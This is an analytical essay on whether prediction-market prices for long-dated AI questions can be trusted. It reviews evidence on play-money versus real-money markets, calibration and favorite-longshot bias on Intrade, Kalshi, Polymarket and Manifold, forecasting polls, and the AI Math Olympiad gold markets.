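One of Maresca's explanations is that distant events are more uncertain, so some of the mispricing on Intrade may have reflected traders' uncertainty. That doesn't fit well with Page and Clemen's results, because they measured calibration. Traders who know less should set less informative prices, but uncertainty alone doesn't make contracts on unlikely events overpriced.

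A better explanation may be that nothing pulled prices in the simulated markets away from the truth. With a safe return of 8% over two years, a trader who believes the chance is 5% will buy YES only below about 4.6% and bet against it only above about 12%. Any price in between can persist, including the correct one. The order book started empty and traders made offers close to their estimates, so prices began near 5% and mostly stayed there. A Manifold market opens at 50%, so its price may stop partway to the correct one if the wait deters traders.

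The simulated traders also had only modest alternatives, since they could not make short-term bets instead, as skilled traders on Intrade could. They may also have been free of some human errors. Maresca cites research in which markets of language models produced smaller bubbles than markets of people.

It is hard to judge how far the results carry over to people. The traders' attitudes to risk came from a few sentences of instructions, and Maresca dropped the most cautious type after pilot runs because it rarely traded. In the published transcript, one trader finished with about a third of its wealth in 56,257 YES contracts at 6 cents each, a bet that would lose its whole stake 19 times out of 20. Each trading prompt also included a reminder of what spare cash could earn elsewhere. Manifold users get no such reminder, so they may be less sensitive to the wait for a payout.

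More importantly, all the trading took place before the two-year wait began, so no news arrived, nobody could sell early and nobody had time to lose interest. Maresca also tested only probabilities of 5% and 95%, whereas many AGI prices are near 50%, where the main danger is that the price stops moving when news arrives.

The simulation is therefore good evidence that opportunity cost alone can drain a market of money and that paying interest brings much of it back, but it is weak evidence that prices set by human traders stay accurate after the money leaves.

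### Play money against real money

The best-known test of play money began as a bet between Emile Servan-Schreiber, who ran the play-money site NewsFutures, and the economist Justin Wolfers, who had argued that forecasting markets needed real money. *Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers, Pennock and colleagues, 2004) compared NewsFutures with TradeSports, a real-money exchange, on 208 American football games over 14 weeks of the 2003 season. The comparison used the last price on each site before noon on the day of the game.

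The two sites were about equally accurate. Prices on TradeSports gave favorites an average chance of 65.1%, and 65.9% of them won. On NewsFutures, the figures were 65.6% and 66.8%. Both sites had an average Brier score of about 0.22. When the researchers entered the two sets of prices in a contest against 1,947 people, NewsFutures ranked 11th and TradeSports 12th after the 14 weeks. The average of all the contestants' forecasts ranked 39th.

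The two sites' prices differed by 3.4 points on average. In theory, someone could have profited on either site by trading on the other's prices, which suggests that the best forecast lay somewhere between them.

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects cancelled out. Real money gives people a stronger reason to look for information, but play money may weight opinions better, because traders get rich on a play-money site by being right, while real wealth can be inherited. Some NewsFutures traders had built up 20,000 times their starting allowance, and the richest could bid for prizes worth a few hundred dollars each month.

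The first effect can make little difference in football, because newspapers and television cover every team and leave little to discover. The outcome also depends heavily on luck. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25, not much worse than either market. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel et al., 2010) found that betting markets were only slightly more accurate than opinion polls across thousands of football games. If almost any sensible method does about equally well on football, we should expect the two markets to tie there, whatever effect money has on harder questions.

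A comparison published in 2006 found that play-money and real-money markets were both reasonably accurate, but that real-money markets were significantly more accurate on non-sports events. This fits the idea that money matters when people have to search for information, as they clearly do for questions about AGI.

The evidence since then is mixed in quality. In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) compares his later play-money site, Hypermind, with the real-money exchanges PredictIt and Betfair on four political events of 2016 and 2017: Brexit, Donald Trump's nomination, Trump's election and Emmanuel Macron's election. Hypermind was the smallest of the three, but on average it was 16% more accurate than PredictIt and 17% more accurate than Betfair. Four events is a very small sample, and he picked them because they were hard to predict. When a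 favorite loses, the market that gave it the lowest probability scores best. A site whose prices were always closer to 50% would therefore score better on upsets but worse over a longer run of ordinary events. Servan-Schreiber also founded both of the play-money sites that did well in these tests, although one of his co-authors on the football test had bet on the other side.

The football prices were taken only hours before the games, so traders lost nothing by tying up their stakes. About 100 people traded each game on NewsFutures, ten times as many as in the market on AGI by 2030. Traders also learned every week whether they had been right, so money could move from bad forecasters to good ones. Bets on AGI can't pay out for years, so a market on it has to rely on other questions to move money to good forecasters.

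### Betting against stating a probability

In 2011, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, started a four-year forecasting tournament between university teams. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, used it to run the first large randomized comparison of prediction markets with prediction polls, in which people state probabilities and receive scores for accuracy. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) reports the results for more than 2,400 people and 261 geopolitical events.

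The researchers randomly assigned each person to trade in a market, forecast alone, or forecast in a team. They ranked traders by earnings and poll forecasters by Brier score. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, teams had up to 15 members and the experiment ran for two ten-month seasons. Random assignment matters because people who choose to trade may know or care more than people who agree to answer a survey.

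In both seasons, the market price was more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. The team polls became more accurate than the market only after the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with a good record, then recalibrated the result. Recalibrating usually meant pushing the result away from 50%, because an average of many cautious guesses tends to be too cautious. Atanasov says in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction* that these steps reduced error by 10–20%.

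The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions. Of these results, this one is the closest to the situation of an AGI market, which will be in that early stage for most of the time it is open.

Atanasov also suggests why the polls did well. After about twenty questions, a forecaster's record was informative enough to help weight their forecasts. Good forecasters changed their estimates often and by small amounts, a pattern an algorithm can detect long before it shows up in trading profits. People who rated themselves as experts on a topic were not reliably more accurate. This is a problem for markets because traders must judge for themselves when they know enough to bet heavily, and Atanasov found that they often judge badly.

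In the tournament's third year, the Good Judgment Project ran a tighter test, in which the same 535 people both traded and stated probabilities. Each trader had to estimate an event's probability before placing an order. They competed for rank and status, and the gift card they received for taking part didn't depend on their profits, so this was in effect a play-money market. It covered 113 questions that stayed open for 102 days on average. The settings for processing the estimates came from earlier data, so the researchers could not tune them to these questions.

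| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.142 |
| Most recent 20% of beliefs only | 0.125 |
| The same, weighted by past accuracy | 0.109 |
| The same, pushed away from 50% | 0.105 |
| Market price | 0.114 |

(These scores are half the published ones, which count both the event and its opposite.)

Most of the improvement came from dropping old estimates and giving more weight to people with good records. The last step doubled the log odds, so that 70% became 84%. This made the stated beliefs a little more accurate, but it did not improve the market price when applied there. The processed beliefs ended up more accurate than the market price, though by a margin small enough to be chance. A plain average of the two was more accurate than the price alone by a statistically significant margin, so the traders evidently knew things that the price didn't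 reflect.

The price did best in busy markets shortly before the question settled. According to an equation fitted to the daily scores, with no gap between the best offers to buy and sell, the price and the stated beliefs were equally accurate about three months before resolution, and the beliefs were more accurate earlier than that. A gap of 20 points, a sign of a thin market, cancelled the price's advantage even on the last day. Similarly, in laboratory experiments, repeated polls beat markets when groups were small and the information was complicated.

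Extending that equation to AGI would be rash. Five years from resolution, it would put the Brier score of the price about 0.40 above that of the beliefs, a gap larger than the entire Brier score from always answering 50%. The finding that thin trading and distant resolution both reduce the accuracy of prices more than that of polls is probably more reliable than the estimated size of the effect.

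Stated beliefs were more accurate than prices early on mostly because they better separated the events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Surprisingly, opportunity cost doesn't seem to have been the main reason. If traders had merely been reluctant to tie up their funds, early prices should have been badly calibrated, and recalibrating them should have fixed the problem. The researchers also found that the missing information wasn't in offers that nobody had accepted. This is a problem for anyone hoping to correct an AGI price with a formula, which can stretch or shrink the price but can't add information that never reached it.

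Early prices were also too high. During the first half of a question's life, events priced between 41% and 50% happened only about a quarter of the time. Most of the questions were about whether something would change before a deadline, such as whether a government would sign an agreement, and usually it didn't. A question about AGI by 2030 has the same form, but AI progress may have little in common with the pace of diplomacy, so cutting a price of 50% to 25% on this evidence would be a mistake.

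The ten most active traders accounted for about a third of all orders and 44% of the shares ordered. So a price can depend mainly on ten people and still be reasonably accurate. But these ten came from a pool of 535 and had other traders to bet against, whereas the AGI market has only ten traders in total.

### What the polls' success does and doesn't carry over to

These experiments are not a good reason to ignore markets and quote expert surveys instead. A typical survey of AI researchers asks each person once and reports the median or average, which is closer to the simple average that lost to the market in both seasons. The polls that won used frequent updates and track records, which such surveys normally lack. The final adjustment can't be safely applied to AI forecasts either. Doubling the log odds turns a 30% chance of AGI into about 16%, and the case for doing so rests on geopolitical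 questions that settled within months.

Weighting forecasters by past accuracy is easier to adopt, since they can build a record on short-term questions about AI before being asked about 2030. But a tournament with ten-month seasons couldn't test whether skill on short-term questions carries over to questions years away.

The randomized comparison doesn't show how superforecasters, the people with the best records in the tournament, would fare against a market, because the researchers moved them into a separate group at the end of each season. Good Judgment's more recent *Testing Polymarket's “Most Accurate” Claim* compares superforecasters with Polymarket on the interest-rate decisions of four central banks. The superforecasters scored better on 76% of days, and their average score was 0.135 against Polymarket's 0.159 (lower is better).

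That is a lead of about 15% over a real-money market. But the 1,756 daily forecasts amount to far fewer independent tests, because forecasts made on successive days before the same meeting share an outcome. The two groups also weren't randomly assigned, and Good Judgment is the superforecasters' own company. Central banks announce their decisions on a schedule, after months of public hints. A good record on those decisions therefore shows skill at weighing plentiful evidence, and is only indirect evidence of skill at judging a technology that doesn't exist yet.

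### The missing experiment

None of these experiments combined human traders, play money and a wait of several years. Maresca tested the long wait, but without human traders. The football study and the Good Judgment Project both had people trading with play money, but the football results came weekly and the project's questions lasted only months. The effects of play money and a long wait may not simply add up. Play money might be harmless when results arrive every Sunday but harmful when traders must stay interested until 2030 for a reward they can't spend.

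A direct test would randomly assign several hundred people either to trade or to state probabilities on the same questions, some settling within weeks and others after three to five years. It would need many long-dated questions and both small and large markets, since we could infer little about a market of ten traders from a result with 500. Maresca notes that long experiments with people would be costly and slow, and that experimenting with interest payments on real platforms raises practical and ethical problems.

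Experimenters could get part of the answer sooner by delaying the payout but not the result. They could use events that settle within a month, pay some traders at settlement, and lock up the stakes and winnings of the others for three years. Both groups would have the same information, so any difference between their prices would come from the delay, and the prices could be scored after a month. Manifold could run such a test in mana at little cost. The test would not show whether people keep revising a forecast for years when nothing happens to prove them right or wrong. Learning that would require running the markets for years.

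## The record of real-money exchanges

On real-money exchanges, people have bet their own money and then waited months for the result, a combination missing from the experiments. Page and Clemen tested their theory about waiting on one such exchange, Intrade. They collected 512,612 trades in 1,787 markets that opened between August 2002 and February 2007. Most of the markets ran for longer than a month, the average was 205 days, and the longest, a political market, ran for 649 days.

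The study estimated how often events happened at each price, using ten random trades from each group of related markets so that a presidential election with tens of thousands of trades counted no more than a contest with a few dozen. Contracts priced at 20% paid off 15.3% of the time, and contracts priced at 80% paid off 87.4% of the time. Most of this bias came from politics, where those contracts paid off 10.9% and 92.8% of the time. Prices in other markets were only slightly off.

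The bias was stronger in trades made more than 100 days before the end, as the theory predicts. To measure the effect of time, Page and Clemen fitted a curve in which

log odds of the price = constant + γ × log odds of the event's true chance.

If γ is 1 and the constant is zero, prices are right. A γ below 1 means that prices sit too close to 50%. Over the whole sample, γ was 0.80. In a version where γ varies with time, it was 0.88 at the end of a market and fell by about 0.001 for each extra day remaining, to about 0.78 with 100 days left and 0.5 with a year left.

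That line can't be extended to an AGI market. γ would reach zero at about 880 days, meaning that prices were unrelated to outcomes, and would be negative at five years, meaning that expensive contracts won less often than cheap ones. Page and Clemen nevertheless conclude that for events a year or more away, a market will "either fail to generate a price or the price will be systematically biased". Their theory supports this better than their data do, since the average market lasted seven months. Outside politics and sport, no market in their sample ran longer than 107 days.

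They also checked that the bias wasn't a fluke of one period. In the later half of the markets, buying every contract above 50% and selling every contract below it would have earned 9.55% on average. A trader with a discount rate of 25% would have gained nothing from this strategy, so impatient traders had little reason to correct these prices.

### Election markets against polls

A more favorable result comes from the Iowa Electronic Markets, the successor to the 1988 election market at the University of Iowa. *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (Berg, Nelson and Rietz, 2008) compared its prices with 964 national polls from the five US presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. The market was closer than the poll to the final result 74% of the time. More than 100 days before the election, it did significantly better than the polls in all five years, with an average error of 2.65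 percentage points compared with 4.49 for the polls.

These markets were small. Nobody could invest more than $500, and in 1988 only 155 people traded contracts, worth $8,123 in total. Even that market beat the polls at long range, which is evidence against dismissing a long-dated price just because few people set it.

It doesn't contradict Page and Clemen, because the contracts were of a different type. A vote-share contract pays a fraction of a dollar equal to the candidate's share of the vote, so its price forecasts a percentage and can't be calibrated the way a probability can. Major-party vote shares are also usually near one half, so both sides of the bet tie up similar amounts of money, and the wait gives them similar reason to leave.

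The polls were also a weak benchmark, because pollsters ask how people would vote today, while traders have to forecast how they will vote in November. Polls typically jump during a party's convention and then fall back, so a trader who knows this can beat the latest poll without any private information. Berg and colleagues used unadjusted polls because many things worth forecasting lack the long polling history needed to work out a correction. Averaging the last five polls changed little. In AI, the alternative to a market price is usually a survey that already asks people for a forecast, so an AGI market has a harder benchmark to beat.

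The 964 polls also cover only five elections. If each election were a coin toss between two equally good methods, the market would still beat the polls in all five about one time in 32.

### Calibration slopes on Kalshi and Polymarket

The newest exchanges provide far more data. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades in 429,000 yes-or-no contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025. Le's method, logistic recalibration, looks for the formula that best turns past prices into the frequencies with which events actually happened. With p for the price and q for the corrected probability, the formula is

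ln(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p)).

The number b is the calibration slope. A slope above 1 means that prices sit too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. The intercept a captures a general lean towards YES or NO. (Page and Clemen's curve runs the other way, from true chances to prices, so their γ of 0.80 corresponds to a slope of 1/0.80, or 1.25.)

Le estimated a separate slope on Kalshi for each combination of six subjects, nine horizons and four trade sizes. The average slope was 0.99 in the last hour before a contract closed and 1.32 when more than a month remained.

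Suppose a contract with more than a month to run costs 10 cents, and the intercept is zero. Its odds are 0.10/0.90, or 0.111. Multiplying the log odds by 1.32 raises the odds to the power 1.32, which gives 0.055. That is a probability of 0.055/1.055, or about 5%. By the same formula, a price of 90 cents becomes a probability of about 95%.

Changing the slope doesn't move a price of 50%, because its log odds are zero. The Manifold market on AGI by 2030 stood at exactly 50%, so correcting it would require a nonzero intercept. In Kalshi's political markets, the intercept was typically about 0.2 in either direction, enough to turn 50% into 45% or 55%, but on average it was close to zero.

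The average slope also hides large differences between subjects. The table gives Le's slopes for Kalshi, and its last column shows what a 10% price would become if the intercept were zero.

| Subject | 1–2 days left | 1 week to 1 month left | More than 1 month left | A 10% price with more than 1 month left becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 | 2% |
| Sports | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 2% |
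| Weather | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 | 5% |
| Crypto | 1.21 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 5% |
| Finance | 0.82 | 1.42 | 1.20 | 7% |
| Entertainment | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.96 | 11% |

Polymarket's prices are a useful check on Kalshi's, but the two don't agree well at the longest horizon. Polymarket's political slope was 1.67 between a week and a month before closing but only 1.08 beyond a month. A 10% political price would become 2% with Kalshi's long-horizon slope and about 8.5% with Polymarket's.

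Some of this disagreement is probably noise. Thousands of trades on one election share a single outcome, and when Le allowed for this, the standard errors grew about fiftyfold. With that correction, roughly half of the variation among the slopes on Kalshi was estimation error.

AI is not one of the six subjects Le compares. On Polymarket, Le's sorting rules left 42.5% of markets in a category called "Other", which includes technology launches and is excluded from the comparison. The average slope across the six subjects is not a reliable substitute for an AI slope, because Le

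 got poor results when predicting one subject's slopes from those of the other five. An AI market might have a slope like that of politics or like that of entertainment, and we can't tell which from these data.

A price with a steep calibration slope can still be useful. Kalshi's political prices had by far the worst calibration of the six subjects but also the best Brier score, 0.119, against 0.156 to 0.185 for the rest. They were good at separating events that happened from events that didn't, even though they were too close to 50%. Political questions may have been easier, but a funder who discarded every badly calibrated price would have discarded the most informative ones on the exchange.

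### Cheap contracts

Buyers' losses are another way to measure the favorite-longshot bias. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) examines 46,282 contracts that closed on Kalshi between 2021 and April 2025. On average, people who paid less than 10 cents for a contract lost over 60% of their money, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit.

On a low-priced contract, a small pricing error is enough to produce a 60% loss. Bürgi and colleagues fitted a line to all their prices, and it implies a true chance of about 8.6% for a 10-cent contract and about 1.4% for a 3-cent contract. Both prices are less than two percentage points too high, yet on those figures the buyer of the 3-cent contract loses more than half the stake on average. For someone who wants a probability, the error in percentage points usually matters more than the buyer's loss. The relative error matters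 more for a very unlikely catastrophe, because using 3% instead of 1.4% would roughly double the estimate of the expected harm.

All of their prices come from the last ten days before closing, and the bias was about as strong on the first of those days as on the last. For a trader who discounts at 5% a year, a ten-day wait costs about 0.14% of the stake, far too little to explain losses like these. Something besides the wait must be causing them, such as people overestimating small chances. The same cause probably affects long-dated markets too, in which case the wait doesn't explain all of their bias.

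Le's average slope of 0.99 in the last hour may differ from this finding because the two studies cover different prices and markets. Le leaves out prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents, while about two-thirds of the prices in the study by Bürgi and colleagues are at most 10 cents or at least 90 cents. Le also includes hourly markets on cryptocurrencies and share indices, which Bürgi and colleagues leave out.

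On Polymarket, the size of the bias depends on how one averages returns. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, used 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026 to calculate what each purchase would have earned if the buyer had held it until the market resolved. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3% when every dollar counted equally, with a margin of error from a 47% loss to an 8% gain. They lost 6.3% when every market counted equally, and gained 4.1% when every group of related markets, such as all the candidates in one election, counted equally.

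The loss becomes a gain because cheap contracts tended to have worse returns in groups with many separate markets and in the groups that attracted the most money. This could matter for AGI, since a series with one contract per year is a group with many separate markets. It is also a reason to be cautious about any single figure for an exchange's bias.

The errors in the middle of the price range were larger, and they are more relevant to most AGI prices. With every market counted equally, contracts bought at 35 to 40 cents paid off about 6 percentage points less often than their prices implied, and contracts bought at 60 to 65 cents paid off about 7 points more often. On these figures, a price of 37 cents would imply a probability of about 31%.

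Polymarket's "Tech" category is the closest any of these studies comes to AI. Across its 3,656 settled markets, purchases below 10 cents lost about 20% on average when markets were weighted equally. When weighted by dollars, the loss was 19%, but the margin of error included zero. The usual bias therefore seems to exist for technology questions, but nobody has split these markets by horizon or separated AI questions from other technology questions.

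Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe don't adjust returns for how long buyers waited. Purchases at 90 cents or more earned 0.83%, with every dollar counted equally. That return would mean a contract was mispriced if it took three days, but over three months a savings account could have earned more. Without knowing how long buyers waited, we can't tell how much of the bias in high-priced contracts is payment for waiting.

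### Does more trading make prices better?

These studies offer little evidence that markets with more trading are better calibrated, though people often cite volume as a reason to trust a price. Page and Clemen found no significant effect of volume on calibration. Bürgi and colleagues sorted Kalshi's contracts into five groups by volume. The group with the least trading had the strongest bias, but the other four showed no clear trend, and the most traded fifth was still biased.

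On Polymarket, bets on unlikely outcomes lost the most in the busiest markets. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe ranked markets by how much people had already traded in them, within the same subject and month. Purchases below 10 cents lost 29% in the busiest quarter and between 4% and 7% in the other three. The researchers mention a possible explanation, which is that the price reflects how the money is split but not how many people bet. If 70% of the money is on one side, the price is 70% whether there are ten independent bettors or a thousand, even though a thousand provide stronger evidence. More bettors can therefore leave the price further from what the evidence supports.

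Large trades weren't better calibrated either. In Kalshi's political markets, Le found a calibration slope of 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts. The gap was smaller on Polymarket and could have been due to chance.

A big market can also attract people who have reasons to move the price. Rothschild and Sethi (2015) examined every trade in Intrade's two-year market on the winner of the 2012 US presidential election. They found widespread wishful thinking, and one well-funded trader who made a sustained and modestly successful attempt to manipulate the price.

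This evidence does not show that a market with ten traders is as good as one with a thousand. Three of the studies left out the thinnest markets. Page and Clemen dropped markets with fewer than five recorded trades or ten contracts, Le dropped those with fewer than ten trades, and Bürgi and colleagues required at least $1,000 of trading. The Manifold market on AGI by 2030, with Ṁ291 traded, would have fallen below the $1,000 cut-off even if one mana were worth a dollar.

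Calibration is also only part of accuracy. A thin market's price can fluctuate randomly and still be right on average, so the market can look well calibrated even though any single price is unreliable. Volume is thus a poor guide to how much to correct a price for bias, but it may still be a reasonable guide to how much one bet could have moved it.

### Following the same market over time

Comparing prices from long before an event with prices from shortly before it doesn't isolate the effect of horizon, because the two groups contain different kinds of question. Exchanges open markets on temperature a day ahead and markets on the next president a year or more ahead. Long-dated prices therefore come disproportionately from elections, where prices are more biased than on other subjects even close to the result. A researcher who pooled all the prices could find that bias grows with horizon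 even if time had no effect on any individual market.

Page and Clemen partly dealt with this by adding each market's subject to their fitted curve, and they still found an effect of time. But the subjects are broad. Politics includes both a market on who will win an election and a market on whether a minister will resign this month, and these differ in more than length.

It's better to follow the same contracts from early in their lives to the end, because the outcomes are then identical at every horizon and any change in calibration must come from the prices. Le did this with 2,859 Kalshi contracts that traded in each of four periods: more than a month before closing, a month to a week before, a week to a day before, and the last day. In politics, the calibration slope was 1.63 in the earliest period, then 1.34, 1.24 and 1.34. In sports, it fell from 1.37 in the earliest period to 0.89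 on the last day.

This is the best evidence here that horizon itself matters, but it also suggests that other factors do. If the intercept is zero, a 10% price on one of these political contracts would be corrected to 5% on the last day and to about 3% with more than a month left, so most of the correction doesn't depend on horizon. In sports, the long-horizon slope was 1.37 for these contracts against 1.74 for all contracts, which suggests that part of the larger figure came from the mix of questions. Too few crypto and weather contracts lasted long enough to give stable results.

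In weather markets, calibration can improve for cheap contracts and worsen for expensive ones as the result approaches. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, followed markets on the day's highest temperature in ten cities. Two days before the peak, contracts costing up to 10 cents were overpriced by almost one point, and this faded as the peak came closer. Contracts at 75 to 95 cents became less well calibrated with time, even though the forecasts as a whole became more accurate, and six hours before the peak they were overpriced by about 10 points. When Qiu and Qiu fitted a flexible correction to earlier months and applied it to July 2026, the scores barely improved, and the gain could have been chance.

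Following the same contracts still leaves a problem that gets worse with longer deadlines. A market on whether something will happen by 2030 can settle as YES on any day before then, but usually as NO only at the deadline. A 2026 sample of all settled markets of this kind would contain the early YES results and almost none of the NOs. Events would appear to happen far more often than their prices implied, even if the prices were perfect. Le's calibration estimates and Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's returns both rely on settled markets. On Polymarket, markets that were still open accounted for 5% of the money spent overall, but 9% in politics and nearly 10% in tech. To avoid the problem, a researcher would have to select markets by opening date and wait until all their deadlines had passed.

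Real-money exchanges have hardly had time to build a record at horizons of five years. In Le's data, the earliest Kalshi trade dates from July 2021 and the earliest Polymarket trade from March 2023. Le's longest category, "more than one month", groups contracts that have five weeks left with contracts that have two years left.

Having too few questions is as much of an obstacle as the wait. Suppose five-year questions priced at 20% were as mispriced as those Page and Clemen studied, so that the events happened 15.3% of the time. A researcher would need about 290 unrelated questions at that price for the 4.7-point gap to be twice the standard error. With ten questions, the standard error would be about 13 points, nearly three times the gap. Many AI questions also depend on the same few developments, so 290 of them would provide much less evidence than 290 unrelated ones.

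## The record of play-money markets, in general and on AI

Manifold can't fill the five-year gap either, because it opened around the end of 2021 and hardly any of its markets have had time to run that long. But its users have settled more than 4,000 markets on AI, so we can compare at least some early prices with what happened.

### Manifold's calibration

Manifold's *Calibration*, the site's page on its own record, gives an overall Brier score of 0.173, based on a random sample of 91,000 trades in settled yes-or-no markets with at least 15 traders. Because Manifold samples trades, a market with 1,000 trades counts a hundred times as much as a market with ten, and a day of heavy trading can count for more than a month of light trading. The score therefore mostly reflects popular markets during periods of heavy trading, and the page does not break it down by horizon.

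Manifold also reports that calibration stops improving somewhere between 10 and 20 traders, but its published curve leaves out every market with fewer than 15. The market on AGI by 2030 has ten traders, at the bottom of that range, so the curve doesn't show how well markets of its size are calibrated. Even well-calibrated prices can carry little information.

*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* (2026) examines time horizon more directly. The study collected every settled yes-or-no market on the site and recorded the price three days after opening, halfway through, and three days before the end. It excluded about a third of the markets as too low in quality because they lasted less than a week or had fewer than three traders.

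About 36% of the markets ended YES. Prices were on average 8 points too high three days after opening, 6 points too high at the midpoint and 1 point too high near the end. The author also calculated a skill score,

1 − Brier score / (r × (1 − r)),

where r is the share of markets in a group that ended YES. A score of 0 means that the prices did no better than giving every market the probability r, and 1 is perfect.

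| Topic | Markets | Ended YES | Skill after 3 days | Skill at midpoint | Skill 3 days before the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 6,584 | 35% | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| OpenAI | 1,314 | 34% | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| AI | 4,215 | 32% | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 37% | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| AI safety | 464 | 24% | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Mathematics | 400 | 35% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

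For the AI markets, a constant forecast of 32% would have scored 0.217. The prices scored 0.181 after three days and 0.149 at the midpoint, so they were informative, but early on they were only slightly better than the constant forecast.

Long markets did worse at the start. In markets that lasted about a year, the price after three days was barely more accurate than a forecast based only on the share of similar markets that ended YES. Thinly traded markets that lasted many months were less accurate than that forecast. Skill rose with trading volume up to about Ṁ10,000, and most of the gain came with the first Ṁ1,000. The author suggests looking for at least Ṁ350 of trading, slightly more than the Ṁ291 in the market on AGI by 2030.

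These results mix the effect of being far from resolution with the effect of being new. A three-day-old market has had little time to attract anyone who knows the subject, but a market with five years left may already have been open for two. An AGI market with only ten small bets is probably closer to the three-day-old market.

A commenter found a more serious problem. The analysis sorts markets by facts nobody knew at the time, such as how long each would last. The author agreed and planned to withdraw the post and rework it. For example, if a market on whether something will happen by 2030 ends YES within five days, the filter drops it, but if it ends YES after a year, it counts as a one-year market. Dropping the quickest results probably removes more YESes than NOs, because a question with a deadline can rarely end NO early. The early prices may therefore have been too high by less than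 8 points.

The average also includes 6,082 markets on users' New Year's resolutions for 2024. Only 16% of those ended YES, and the early prices scored as badly as a constant forecast of 36%. Traders who overestimate how often people keep their resolutions don't necessarily overestimate AI. In an older analysis by Vincent Luczkow, which Manifold cites, prices at the midpoint were close to the observed frequencies. It is therefore premature to subtract 8 points from an AGI price.

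### The same questions on several platforms

Comparing overall Brier scores across platforms is misleading, because a site full of easy questions will have a good score. *Calibration City*, by the developer wasabipesto, describes a fairer method, matching markets on the same question across different sites and scoring them against each other. By mid-2025 this had produced 931 linked markets from Kalshi, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket.

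No platform won on every topic. Kalshi led overall by a few percent, Kalshi and Polymarket did well on sports, and Metaculus did best on scientific questions. Manifold ranked low enough that Austin Chen, one of its founders, wrote that he was "slightly peeved". One month before closing, 62% of the markets were within 30 points of the right answer. (The project equates this with a Brier score of 0.09, but 0.09 is the score of a forecast exactly 30 points out, so it isn't the average.)

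Ryan Kidd, one of the project's donors, worried that a record built on short, resolved markets might not apply to the long-dated AI questions he cared about most. The developer agreed that it might not.

Manifold says it beat real-money markets in the 2022 US midterms and came close to FiveThirtyEight, a site known for its statistical election forecasts. That is a good result for play money, but a national swing moves many races in the same direction, so one election night is a much smaller test than the same number of independent races would be.

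Metaculus is a useful comparison because its forecasters don't stake anything, so a long-dated question takes up only their attention. On 64 questions that a bot had copied from Metaculus to Manifold, the average Brier score was 0.084 for Metaculus and 0.107 for Manifold, and Metaculus did better on 48 of them. The person who made the comparison worked for Metaculus, many of the questions were about the war in Ukraine, and Metaculus had far more forecasters on them. The result therefore doesn't separate the effect of stakes from the effect of thin participation, but that isn't necessary for choosing between a thin Manifold price and a busy Metaculus question.

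### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

One of Manifold's biggest AI markets grew out of an argument between two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest of six problems for school students. In February 2022 Christiano recorded an 8% chance from himself, and at least 16% from Yudkowsky, that an AI would win gold at an IMO through 2025 held after the AI was built. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* pays out on YES if either of them acknowledges that an AI has won gold. By July 2025 the market had 2,900 traders, a pool of Ṁ100,000 and Ṁ5 million in trading volume.

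Early on, one trader bet the price down from 58% to 40%. Even 40% was much closer to the eventual result than either researcher's forecast. But a new Manifold market opens at 50%, so some of this accuracy came from the default. Whenever experts think an event is unlikely and it then happens, a price that stayed near 50% will have been closer to the result than their forecasts.

The price jumped in July 2024, when Google DeepMind announced that its systems had reached silver-medal level, and it was 82% early in 2025. A second Manifold market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, covered only the 2025 contest and had tighter rules. The AI had to work within the human time limits and without the internet, and reliable publications had to report the result within a month. That market was at 77% when it was small, later at 51%, and at 38% shortly before the contest.

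| Market on an AI winning IMO gold | When | Traders | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any contest up to 2025 | Early 2025 | not recorded | 82% |
| Any contest up to 2025 | Shortly before the 2025 contest | 2,900 | 45% |
| 2025 contest, tighter rules | Earliest price | 52 | 77% |
| 2025 contest, tighter rules | Spring 2025 | 142 | 69% |
| 2025 contest, tighter rules | Later | 206 | 51% |
| 2025 contest, tighter rules | Shortly before the contest | 318 | 38% |

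In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. The 82% price would have had a Brier score of 0.03. The 45% price had a score of 0.30, worse than always answering 50%. Prices in both markets moved away from the correct answer as the contest approached, even as more people traded. The market with 2,900 traders did only slightly better than the one with 318.

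The traders had reasons to sell. In spring 2025, leading language models scored below 5% on the US olympiad, which helps select the American team for the IMO, though Google's Gemini 2.5 soon reached about 25%. But the models that won gold were unreleased, so traders could learn little about them from tests of public models.

The companies were also lucky. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five problems they solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. If the contest had included two problems like the sixth, both companies would have missed gold, and a price of 45% would now look like good judgement. We can't tell from a single result whether the traders were wrong or unlucky.

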